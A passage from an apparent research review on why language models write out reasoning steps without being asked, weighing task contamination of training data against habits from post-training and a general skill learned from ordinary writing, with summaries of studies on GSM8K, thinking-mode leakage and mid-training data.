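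The developers of Olmo 3 also ran a tool that searched the mid-training data for questions from any benchmark in their test suite, including the benchmarks' training questions, and removed the matches. If the tool worked as intended, the model had seen huge numbers of problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH by the start of post-training, but none of the originals during mid-training. The result is task contamination with hardly any test-set contamination, so a developer can truthfully report having removed the benchmarks even though the model has practised the task extensively.

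The practice has continued. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model for mathematics, describes adding "a substantial proportion of explicit reasoning traces" to the pretraining data to give the model a better start before post-training. Some developers of widely used models, including Qwen's, haven't published their pretraining mixtures, so researchers have to infer what they can from the models' behaviour, such as how Qwen2.5 models respond to a question with no chat formatting.

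In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe training on the test task as a growing set of practices that draw on knowledge of how others will evaluate the model. They distinguish these practices from training on leaked test data. The practices are not cheating, but the three argue that they still distort comparisons, because one model may have trained more on the task than another.

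These disclosures show that developers routinely train models on worked solutions to problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, often before any instruction tuning. The contamination explanation depends on this. But the developers measured whether the data improved accuracy, and they didn't report how often their models wrote out steps when asked for only the answer.

### Evidence for task contamination in general

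Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination in 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to open models such as LLaMA and Vicuna, using 16 classification data sets and Spider, a test of writing database queries. Their four methods have different weaknesses:

- Searching the training data for examples of the task. This is reliable when it finds something, but they could do it only for Alpaca and Vicuna, whose fine-tuning data are public and small.
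- Asking the model to produce training examples for a task. This works only on models that follow instructions.
- Checking whether the model's output exactly matches the data set. This works for database queries but not for one-word labels, which a model could simply guess.
- Comparing accuracy on data sets published before and after the collection of the model's training data. This can catch contamination that the other methods miss, but accuracy can differ for other reasons too.

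The comparison by date produced the broadest result. On the older data sets, models were significantly more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. In 51 combinations of model and data set, the data set was newer than the training data and the model couldn't produce examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

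Newer data sets might just be harder. To account for this, Li and Flanigan removed tasks already known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K and the shuffled-objects task. Among the remaining data sets, they found no relationship between a data set's age and how well a model fine-tuned for the task did on it.

Li and Flanigan also considered whether instruction tuning had made GPT-3 better at everything. Between two successive versions, accuracy rose on data sets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement should have raised accuracy on both, so they concluded that the instruction tuning favoured particular older data sets. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's instruction tuning covered common benchmarks, as Chen and colleagues supposed.

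The search of the training data was less convincing. Vicuna's fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on that task than LLaMA, its base model. But Alpaca, also based on LLaMA, improved by 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples. Either the search missed some examples, or scores can rise that much without contamination.

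For Spider, Li and Flanigan withheld the database's table and field names and checked whether models could reproduce the original queries exactly. Models that did so more often also scored higher on the normal test. The correlation was strong, though it is reported as R = 0.88 in the text and R² = 0.88 in the chart. Li and Flanigan say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from contamination.

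This is good evidence that contamination is common and can inflate scores, but not that it makes models write out their reasoning. Apart from GSM8K, almost all the tasks call for a label, so training on them would, if anything, encourage short answers. GPT-3.5, for example, could produce training examples for BoolQ, whose answers are yes or no. In the study by Lei and colleagues, newer models rarely reasoned about yes/no questions by default. That fits the contamination view, but nobody has shown that those models trained on BoolQ, and yes/no questions may need less reasoning.

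### Where the inference from ChatGPT falls short

Chen and colleagues couldn't see ChatGPT's training data, so they inferred its contents from ChatGPT's behaviour and then used that inference to explain the same behaviour. The angle brackets independently support the inference for GSM8K, but the paper has no comparable evidence for the other data sets.

CommonsenseQA shows how this inference can go wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was trained on this dataset with step-by-step instructions, partly because adding the instruction didn't help. But the instruction didn't help GPT-3 either, whose accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and they don't conclude that GPT-3 was trained on the dataset. A simpler explanation for both results is that written steps don't help much with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

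Chen and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's behaviour to instruction tuning, which they call the main difference between it and GPT-3. But their GPT-3 scores on GSM8K and MultiArith are identical to those that Kojima and colleagues obtained from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Two instruction-tuned versions also gave one-line answers to the question about the tower of blocks. So instruction tuning alone can't explain the difference. The content of the instruction data might explain it, or the reinforcement learning from human feedback that ChatGPT also went through. People may have preferred answers with explanations, which would have encouraged worked solutions without any contamination.

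A model that shows its working when given no instruction isn't disobeying one, and the same is true in the thinking-off condition that Lei and colleagues used. The closest Chen and colleagues came to asking for a direct answer was the answer cue, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% with no instruction to 44.0%. This drop suggests that the cue often stopped ChatGPT from reasoning, although Chen and colleagues worry that it may struggle to follow other instructions on tasks it has memorised. They don't report how many replies contained steps in either condition, so it's unclear whether the 44.0% came entirely from direct answers or partly from replies that still included working. The study shows that ChatGPT reasoned without being asked, but gives little evidence on whether it would do so against instructions, as some of the models tested by Lei and colleagues did.

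Arithmetic differs from the other tasks in more than how often it appears in training data. Arithmetic problems break naturally into calculations, and people expect to see working. Chen and colleagues don't count the dates task among those that ChatGPT had trained on with step-by-step instructions, yet ChatGPT's scores on it followed much the same pattern as on GSM8K. It scored 46.1% with the answer cue, 68.0% with no instruction and 70.7% with the step-by-step instruction. This suggests that ChatGPT was writing out steps on the dates task too. Perhaps it had trained on similar date problems, or perhaps counting days was close enough to arithmetic to bring out the same response. If the habit spreads that easily to related tasks, it is harder to distinguish from a general skill.

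The last letters results are still hard to reconcile with the skill explanation, because steps helped so much and ChatGPT didn't seem to write them without being asked. But a request to join letters looks like a request for a short string, and people rarely explain how they joined them. ChatGPT may have given short answers because it had seen few worked solutions to such puzzles, or because it had learned that people usually want a short answer. The other tasks don't settle which. On coin flips, which ask a yes/no question, ChatGPT got only 34.0% right even with the step-by-step instruction. This is worse than guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no usable yes or no.

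Comparing more of today's models in the same way is unlikely to help much, because developers now train so many of them on worked solutions that it's hard to find a capable model without that exposure. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the solutions, then ask each for only the answer. Even if this showed that the solutions cause the habit, researchers would need newly written problems to find out whether a model was working through its steps or remembering them.

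## The view that reasoning in writing is a general habit or skill

The two alternatives to task contamination explain written reasoning as a habit or skill that is not limited to particular kinds of problem. The post-training view is that models pick up the habit in post-training and apply it to any question that calls for reasoning. The skill view is that models learn from ordinary writing, especially mathematical writing, how to reach an answer through intermediate steps, and that they use such steps where they help. If the skill view is right, "contamination" is the wrong word, because training data is meant to teach skills like this.

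### A hidden request for steps

*Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* states the post-training view most clearly. Developers now include many step-by-step solutions in post-training, and the paper suggests that the resulting models behave as if every question ended with "Let's think step by step". It calls this a hidden chain-of-thought prompt. A user who adds "Please only provide the final answer" is then contradicting the hidden prompt.

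The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on a rewritten GSM8K. They changed the numbers in each problem, then had GPT-4o change the story while keeping the arithmetic. For example, a problem about dance classes became one about a chef's meals. The table shows accuracy in percent with different sentences added to the problem.

| Added to the problem | Qwen | Llama |
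|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.69 | 94.99 |
| "A simple answer will do." | 93.25 | 94.69 |
| "Please respond as concisely as you can." | 67.70 | 93.40 |
| "Answer in the briefest way you can." | 38.67 | 93.10 |
| "Answer directly, no thinking required." | 38.59 | 86.96 |
| "Just tell me the result." | 38.44 | 39.58 |
| "Please only provide the final answer." | 38.43 | 46.32 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" made little difference compared with adding nothing, as with ChatGPT on GSM8K.

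The researchers tried 50 wordings in all. Qwen scored between 36% and 40% on 45 of them, so it seems to have treated almost any request for brevity as a ban on written reasoning. Llama's scores ranged from 33% with "Answer only, no reasoning allowed" to 95% with a request to answer in a single word or phrase if possible. Llama is very unlikely to have scored 95% by following that request.

That inference relies on accuracy scores, because the paper doesn't report how many replies contained steps. It is still reasonable, since Llama sometimes wrote out its steps even when asked for only an answer. When the researchers started the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, both models got fewer than 10% of the six-step problems right.

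When asked for only the final answer, the two models solved around 70% of two-step problems and far fewer of the longer ones. Llama's accuracy stayed fairly steady from four steps to six. It may have ignored the request more often as the problems got harder, but ignoring it equally often at every length would have produced much the same scores, because Llama was mostly wrong on these problems when it gave only the answer.

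One of the paper's results fits poorly with the metaphor of a hidden prompt. The researchers put "Let's think step by step" in the system prompt, where developers give a model standing instructions, and kept the user's request for only the final answer. If the habit worked like an instruction, stating it openly should have strengthened it. On the original GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 41.69% to 42.46%, and Llama's from 47.00% to 50.27%. Qwen scored 95.38% and Llama 91.13% with a different system prompt, which told the model to apologise, explain that a simple reply could not be correct, and then work through the problem. The models needed an instruction that made clear which request to ignore, and "Let's think step by step" didn't do that.

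The paper's best evidence for a general habit comes from fine-tuning each model on 8,000 replies to GSM8K and MATH training problems. In most of these replies, the model declined to give a bare answer and reasoned instead. Although the training problems were all mathematical, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy under short-path prompts rose from 64.64% to 87.86% on a collection of multiple-choice tasks that included logical deduction and film recommendations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same tasks barely changed, from 48.20% to 48.44%, so a model does not always generalise the habit this way.

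### What rewritten problems can rule out

Both models solved about 95% of the rewritten problems when allowed to show their working. They can't have been copying stored solutions to the originals, because those solutions would have had the wrong numbers.

But the rewriting kept the structure and difficulty of each problem on purpose. A model that had trained on thousands of similar word problems, as OLMo 2 had, would be just as familiar with these as with the originals. Success on the new problems is evidence against memorization of particular test items, but it is very little evidence about task contamination. To test for familiarity with the task, researchers would have to change the kind of problem rather than its details.

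The paper also reports a sign that the models had memorised some answers. Under short-path prompts, they did better on the original GSM8K than on the rewritten version, but there was no such gap when they could show their working. This is plausible because memorised answers would help most when there is no room to calculate. However, the effect looks small in the main results. Qwen scored 41.69% on the original problems and 38.43% on the rewritten ones, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.00% and 46.32%.

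### Models with a thinking switch

Researchers can also study post-training using models that let the user turn thinking off, because developers train these models on replies both with and without thinking. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 80,000 mathematics examples each. The first version's training data contained only long replies with thinking, the second's contained only ordinary replies without thinking, and the third's contained a mixture.

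On MATH-500 with thinking off, the version trained only on ordinary replies averaged 430 tokens and got 53.10% right. It never used words such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively", which the researchers counted as signs of reflection. The mixed version averaged 2,971 tokens, got 77.42% right and used such words 64,622 times over the whole evaluation. Training on thinking replies had changed how the model wrote with thinking off, an effect the researchers call leakage.

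Changing the training mixture reduced leakage. Replies with thinking off became shorter when the mixture had more data overall, a larger share of no-thinking data, or different questions for the two modes. Training on thinking replies first and introducing the mixture afterwards also helped. With 20,000 examples, this two-phase order cut the average reply on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. A recipe that combined two phases with 140,000 examples cut the average from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the count of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with accuracy unchanged at about 63%.

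These numbers vary considerably. Two mixed models each had 80,000 training examples, but one averaged 1,086 tokens and the other almost three times as many. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the second model averaged only 854 tokens with thinking off and used one reflection word in total, so the leakage did not simply increase with difficulty.

The definition of reasoning is also a problem. Wang and colleagues describe the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as answering without reasoning, but its replies on MATH-500 averaged 703 tokens, which is far too long for bare answers, so it was writing worked solutions. The no-thinking examples in their own training data also had written solutions, because they came from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with solutions included. A long, self-correcting style of reasoning leaked from the thinking mode into no-thinking replies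 that would have contained steps anyway. The experiment shows that post-training can spread a way of reasoning from one mode to another, but it doesn't explain why the model was already writing ordinary solutions.

Although all the training examples were mathematics, Wang and colleagues also found leakage on general-knowledge questions, as the post-training view predicts. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) argues that a better training mixture may never separate the modes completely, because both use the same parameters. Its design separates the modes within the network, and the resulting model gave shorter no-thinking replies with far less leakage.

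### Reinforcement learning without written solutions

The contamination view depends on worked solutions being in the training data, but reinforcement learning can work without them. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics with thinking turned off throughout, and based the reward only on whether the final answer was correct.

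After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its replies grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode, so the training may have taught the model to reason better, or may only have led it to use more of the reasoning it already did in that mode.

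At each layer, the researchers identified eight directions that captured how the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, differed between the two modes. While the trained model was writing, they replaced its values along those directions with the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9% in the same test, so the swap removed 75% of the gain from training. As a control, they swapped values along eight directions that captured general variation in the activations, which removed only 22% of the gain. Giving the original model the trained model's values produced half the gain. Each figure is based on 180 replies, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference from the control is large.

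In a second experiment, the researchers amplified the changes that training had made to the model's weights. When they tripled the changes, 51% of replies contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had not opened one. The marker appeared near the end of the reply, where it would appear in thinking mode.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest why rewarding correct answers would have this effect. The original model's correct replies resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than its wrong replies to the same question did. A single training step based on those rewards moved the activations towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among replies to the same question, the step moved the activations slightly the other way.

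Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found much the same with a wider range of training methods. They trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B by reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning on examples and by having the model learn from its own outputs. Nine of the trained versions improved while their activations shifted towards thinking mode. Reversing the shift removed between 42% and 79% of the improvement. Pushing the original models in the thinking direction, without any training, reproduced at least 92% of the best trained version's gain. These estimates cover only one direction in the activations, so other forms of leakage could add to them.

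Both studies are evidence that contamination isn't the only cause of written reasoning. They don't show that reasoning would appear in a model that had never seen worked solutions, because these models already had a thinking mode that the training could build on. The researchers also only turned thinking off, so the results don't show whether models would still reason in writing when told not to.

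### Reasoning in base models

Wang and Zhou (2024) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* that base models produce written reasoning, although it is rarely their most likely output. This suggests that post-training is not its only source.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In greedy decoding, a program always takes the most likely one. Wang and Zhou instead took each of the ten most likely first tokens and decoded greedily from there, which gave ten replies to every question. The prompt was just the question between "Q:" and "A:".

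One GSM8K problem is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, gave the wrong answer, "$60.00". When decoding started from the tenth most likely first token instead, the reply began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

Wang and Zhou picked out such replies by the model's confidence in its answer. For each token of the answer, they took the probability of the most likely token (p₁) and of the runner-up (p₂), then averaged the difference:

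confidence = average of (p₁ − p₂) over the tokens of the answer

The confidence was 0.029 for the $60 reply and 0.994 for the $64 one. In the first 100 GSM8K problems, the most confident of the ten replies contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. Choosing replies by confidence raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version, and raised Mistral-7B's from 9.9% to 25.1%.

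So these base models could already write useful steps, but they usually answered directly. After instruction tuning, the reasoning ranked higher in the list. This suggests that models learn the ability in pretraining, and that post-training makes them use it by default. The finding is some evidence against a strong version of the contamination view, in which a problem alone is enough to make a base model write a solution. However, the "Q:" and "A:" layout may suggest a short answer, as in a list of trivia questions. Both models date from 2023, and later base models such as OLMo 2 have had far more deliberate training on worked solutions.

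The skill view gets some support from a task outside mathematics, for which worked solutions must be rare in any training data. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large whether celebrities were born in an even or an odd year. It got 57% right with greedy decoding, barely better than guessing, and 95% with their method. The good replies gave the year first, as in "1964, an even year" for Nicolas Cage.

The method helped less on more artificial tasks. When a question described two possible coin flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with four it rose only from 48% to 55%. Wang and Zhou connect this to how prominent a task is in pretraining data, though they didn't measure that. They also saw the model write out the flips one by one and lose track of the coin's state, so in those cases it had the habit of writing steps but couldn't carry them out reliably.

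### Why steps help when no one has written the solution

A supporter of the skill view has to explain how a model could learn useful steps without seeing solutions. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain this by how information is spread across text. Most documents cover a few closely related things. A page about France gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but the page about France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital does better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", because each step then connects two things that often appear together.

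In terms of probability, suppose a model has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = the sum, over the possible values of B, of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose A makes B 90% likely, and C is 90% likely with B and 10% likely without it. Then C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% likely given A. A model that estimated C directly from A would have no examples to learn from.

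Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables where the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. They assume a training objective that also pulls every prediction towards a uniform guess. For variables that aren't neighbours, the direct estimate is then a uniform guess. The estimate made through the intermediate variables is a weighted average of the true probability and the uniform guess, so it is always closer to the truth. They call this difference the reasoning gap.

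They then trained small language models on artificial data to see whether the gap appeared in practice. Each data set described 100 linked variables with values of 0 or 1. A training sample listed the values of a few variables, and certain pairs never appeared in the same sample. The researchers tested the models on those pairs, either asking for the probability at once or letting the model generate any other variables first.

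When the samples contained closely linked variables, the models did better with steps, and the steps they generated worked about as well as ideal ones. Irrelevant steps didn't help. Steps gave little or no advantage when each sample included nearly all the variables, or for pairs that had often appeared together in training, because direct estimates were already accurate. Word problems plausibly work the same way, because training text often contains 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 but seldom contains a problem about a cafeteria's apples next to its answer, 9.

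This explains well why steps help, but it explains less well why models write them unasked. Every training sample named a target variable, listed other variables, and ended with the target, so the data always went from a question through intermediate values to an answer. The models would have learned to write other variables first whether or not that was useful. Those trained on nearly complete samples also wrote long lists of variables, and gained almost nothing from them. Their habit seems to have followed the format of the data, which is closer to what the contamination view would predict. Prystawski and colleagues caution that their artificial worlds are much simpler than those people reason about in language.

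### What post-training adds to the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to reason from the decision to use it. They compared base models with reasoning models built from them. Some of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, and others by distillation, which means fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model (here, DeepSeek-R1).

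The researchers used an automatic method to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 types, each with its own function in the reasoning. For each type, they found a pattern that, when added to the base model's activations, would push it towards that kind of reasoning. The base model then wrote the solution, while the reasoning model determined which pattern to apply and when.

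Steering the base model closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over three mathematics tests, but only 11% when they were distilled. For one pair with 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, and the steered base model scored 95.5%, although steering affected only about one token in nine. For a distilled model of the same size, steering brought the base model only to 78.4%, compared with 97.6% for the distilled model.

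Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also reflect a limitation of their method. "When" here refers to the point in a solution at which to check a result, for instance, not to whether the model should write a solution at all.

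The finding shows that the base models had much of the ability before reinforcement learning, but not how they acquired it. All four models trained by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5, whose developers haven't published its pretraining mixture. Qwen2.5 could have learned to reason from ordinary mathematical writing, as the skill view holds, or from a huge number of worked solutions to benchmark-like problems.

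### Does difficulty prompt the steps?

A model with a general skill should write steps when a question is hard and skip them when it is easy. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, saw ChatGPT do roughly this. They gave it 401 arithmetic expressions, each after the word "Calculate:". It answered easy ones directly, but for long ones such as (88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27) it often simplified the brackets first and worked towards the result. When they explicitly told it to go step by step, accuracy fell from 74% to 66% overall and from 68% to 64% on the long expressions.

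The steps were also easy to suppress. When the system prompt told ChatGPT "You are an accurate calculator", it gave only answers. GPT-4 received a similar message but still worked through every long expression and got 96% of them right. The evidence is limited because there were only 25 long expressions and Yuan and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT wrote steps for each type. They say ChatGPT was very likely to get long expressions wrong when it answered directly, but with the calculator message its accuracy on them fell only from 68% to 64%, a difference of one expression.

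Even a clear link between difficulty and written steps wouldn't show that reasoning in writing is a general skill, because difficulty is correlated with how problems appear in training data. Text that contains "5 + 9" usually gives 14 straight away, while long expressions with brackets mostly appear in exercises that show how to simplify them. A model that only imitated this text would also write steps for the long expressions. Cases where difficulty and training data predict different behavior are more informative, and they count against the skill view. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote something before nearly every elementary mathematics answer, though it rarely needed to. ChatGPT didn't write out its steps when joining the last letters of words, where doing so would have helped greatly.

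### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations predict that a post-trained model will write out steps when given a hard mathematics problem with no instruction, so the results for GSM8K and MATH can't show which is correct. Their predictions differ in other cases. The table gives each view in its pure form and assumes the prompt contains only the question.

| Case | Task contamination | General habit from post-training | General skill from ordinary writing |
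|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task, steps would help | Mostly bare answers | Steps | Steps |
| Unfamiliar reasoning task, easy without steps | Mostly bare answers | Steps | Mostly bare answers |
| Familiar mathematics, easy without steps | Steps | Steps | Mostly bare answers |
| Base model, hard mathematics | Steps, if its training data included worked solutions to similar problems | Mostly bare answers | Steps |
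| Post-trained model that never saw worked solutions in mathematics, hard mathematics | Mostly bare answers | Steps, carried over from explanations in other subjects | Steps, learned from other writing |

Supporters of either view can explain away a result that seems to contradict it. If a model writes steps on an apparently new task, a supporter of the contamination view can reply that the task resembles one with worked solutions. If the model doesn't write steps, a supporter of the post-training view can reply that the question didn't seem to need an explanation. The predictions are only useful if researchers decide before the test which tasks count as familiar and which questions call for reasoning.

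The explanations can also be true together. A base model could learn to write solutions from its pretraining data, and post-training could then make that its usual response. The explanations differ on which parts are necessary. If developers removed worked mathematics solutions from every stage of training but kept explanations in other subjects, the contamination view predicts that models would mostly stop writing out their steps in mathematics, while the other two views predict that they would continue. If developers kept the solutions in pretraining but used only short answers in post-training, the post-training view predicts the largest drop in written-out steps.

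## Whether changing the training data changes the habit

Testing these predictions directly requires control over the training data and a lot of computing power, so the first evidence came from comparing existing models.

### Base models given only a question

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply gave an answer, correct or not, or only continued the text.

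The three Qwen2.5 models answered every question when the prompt contained only the question. Llama-3.1-8B and two DeepSeek models answered more often when Liu and colleagues put the question inside a template, a fixed passage describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and they call it a nearly pure base model.

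Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored highest when it received only the question. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Average of five mathematics benchmarks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen's chat format, with a request to reason step by step | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four examples, then the question | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| Conversation template | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper prints 0.2 for one of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, in the question-only condition, but the average only works out if the score was 20.0.)

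Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost certainly wrote out its working for many of the MATH-500 problems, although the prompt included no instruction to do so. Its score of 69% would be very hard to reach by giving only final answers. Qwen3-235B, a much larger and later model, got only 40.65% of mathematics problems right when Lei and colleagues started its answer for it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models had trained on joined text, in which each question runs straight into its answer without any chat markers. Pretraining on such text teaches a model to predict both parts:

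log P(question, answer) = log P(question) + log P(answer | question)

Instruction tuning trains a model on the second term, so a model pretrained on joined text has already had something like instruction tuning, which is the contamination explanation applied to a base model. The difference is that in joined text, the question alone signals that an answer comes next.

Qwen's own reports support part of this. Liu and colleagues, citing the Qwen2.5-Math report, say the model's pretraining included question-answer pairs of the kind used to train chat models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite an earlier Qwen report as saying that pretraining included instruction data. But the joined layout is a guess based on how the models behave.

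The answering rate doesn't measure whether the models wrote out their steps, because a bare "9" would have counted as an answer. The models were never told to leave out their reasoning, so none of them disobeyed an instruction. The questions came from MATH's training set, which developers use freely, so a perfect answering rate on them may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

DeepSeek-V3-Base complicates the contrast with Qwen because it could reason in writing but needed more prompting to start. It was the least likely to answer a bare question, but inside the template it wrote out solutions and even corrected itself, with phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." Templates could also lower scores. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% with the conversation template and 33.1% without one. Given a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% from either starting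 point, so much of what the training seemed to teach was an ability that the template had suppressed.

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) also attributes unrequested reasoning to pretraining. It reports that recent small models often open with phrases like "Let's break this down into steps" when asked a direct question. The attribution to pretraining is an interpretation of this behavior, and the paper does not test the cause.

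Liu and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and trained it further on competition problems joined to their solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy much more than it had raised the original Llama's. But they did not compare how often each model answered a bare question, which is the behaviour they had set out to explain.

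They also found a reason not to assume that longer replies contain more reasoning. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides each reply's training signal by the reply's length, so a long wrong reply gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. When the researchers removed this division and another adjustment, wrong replies became much shorter.

### Giving every model the same practice

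Qwen and Llama differ in much more than whether their training data joined questions to answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues isolated the effect of training on a task by giving all the models the same extra training on it and looking at which differences remained. This method doesn't require knowing what each model had already trained on.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining. They then fitted this equation:

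A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, α is how fast it rises from there, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same amount of computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

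The researchers next fine-tuned every model on about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions before testing it on GSM8K, and on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU. The newer models' advantage on each benchmark became small and statistically insignificant. The older models had improved far more, presumably because their earlier training included less material of this kind. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned some older models in the same way and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned models led by roughly as much as the newer models had, and further training of both groups removed the gap.

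The multiple-choice benchmarks show that this kind of learning can be tied to the form of a question. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage in the usual version, which scores the answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. They gained a large advantage when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because the same questions produced a gap in only one of the two forms.

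For GSM8K, this is strong evidence that practice on similar problems explains most of the difference in accuracy between older and newer models. It is only indirect evidence about spontaneous reasoning, because every GSM8K prompt contained five examples and the researchers measured only accuracy. A model that always writes steps could get the same score as one that writes them only after seeing examples.

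### Models pretrained on known solutions

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by pretraining models from scratch. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of them trained on mathematical web pages and mathematical code, plus some mixture of problems with machine-written solutions. The main collections were:

- TinyGSM, with 12.3 million problems modelled on GSM8K, each solved by a short computer program.
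- OpenMathInstruct1, with 1.8 million problems based on GSM8K and MATH, also solved in code but with a different layout.
- OpenMathInstruct2, with 14 million problems based on the same two benchmarks, solved in plain English.

The researchers joined each problem to its solution without chat formatting, the layout that Liu and colleagues suspected in Qwen's data. Each collection has features that are easy to search for, so the researchers could tell which one a model's reply followed. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

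Each model quickly came to write mostly in one format. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had trained on all three collections was writing almost entirely in TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. A 1-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining data moved to plain English instead, even though that had been its least common format at the start and had been less accurate than TinyGSM's.

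The amount of each kind of data also affected which format a model used after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained one small model on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. At first, 62% of its replies were in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM's. A second model, trained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, started with similar proportions but moved to OpenMathInstruct1's format, and its accuracy fell.

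Even a model trained only on TinyGSM came to follow the dataset's conventions more closely during reinforcement learning, including the quotation marks around a restatement of the question.

This study changed the pretraining data and measured the form of the written solutions as well as their accuracy, so it bears more closely on the habit than studies of accuracy alone. The solutions in pretraining supplied the formats, and reinforcement learning made one of them the default. That fits the contamination view of where written solutions come from and the post-training view of why models write them so consistently. But every mixture in the main experiments included worked solutions, so the experiments tested which kind of working a model produces, not whether it shows working at all. They don't show what reinforcement learning would do to a model pretrained without worked solutions.

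### Adding solutions to Llama

Llama is a useful subject because some of its base models don't readily write solutions. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same reinforcement learning on MATH problems. The prompt contained only "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". Qwen wrote coherent reasoning, and its correct replies grew steadily longer. Llama typically opened with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Llama's accuracy barely improved on most tests and fell on GSM8K.

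Rewarding correct answers does not make every model write out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and Llama may have produced too little useful reasoning in response to this prompt for training to reinforce.

The *OctoThinker* researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training before the reinforcement learning and varied the data:

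- Web pages from a collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to much higher accuracy after reinforcement learning. Pages from FineMath helped only slightly, and the model still opened with an answer box and then repeated the word "Solution".
- Replacing a tenth of the web pages with short worked solutions gave no further improvement.
- Replacing a tenth with long reasoning traces improved accuracy considerably, but the replies suddenly became very long and the training became unstable.
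- Adding 1% of general instruction data made the short solutions more useful.

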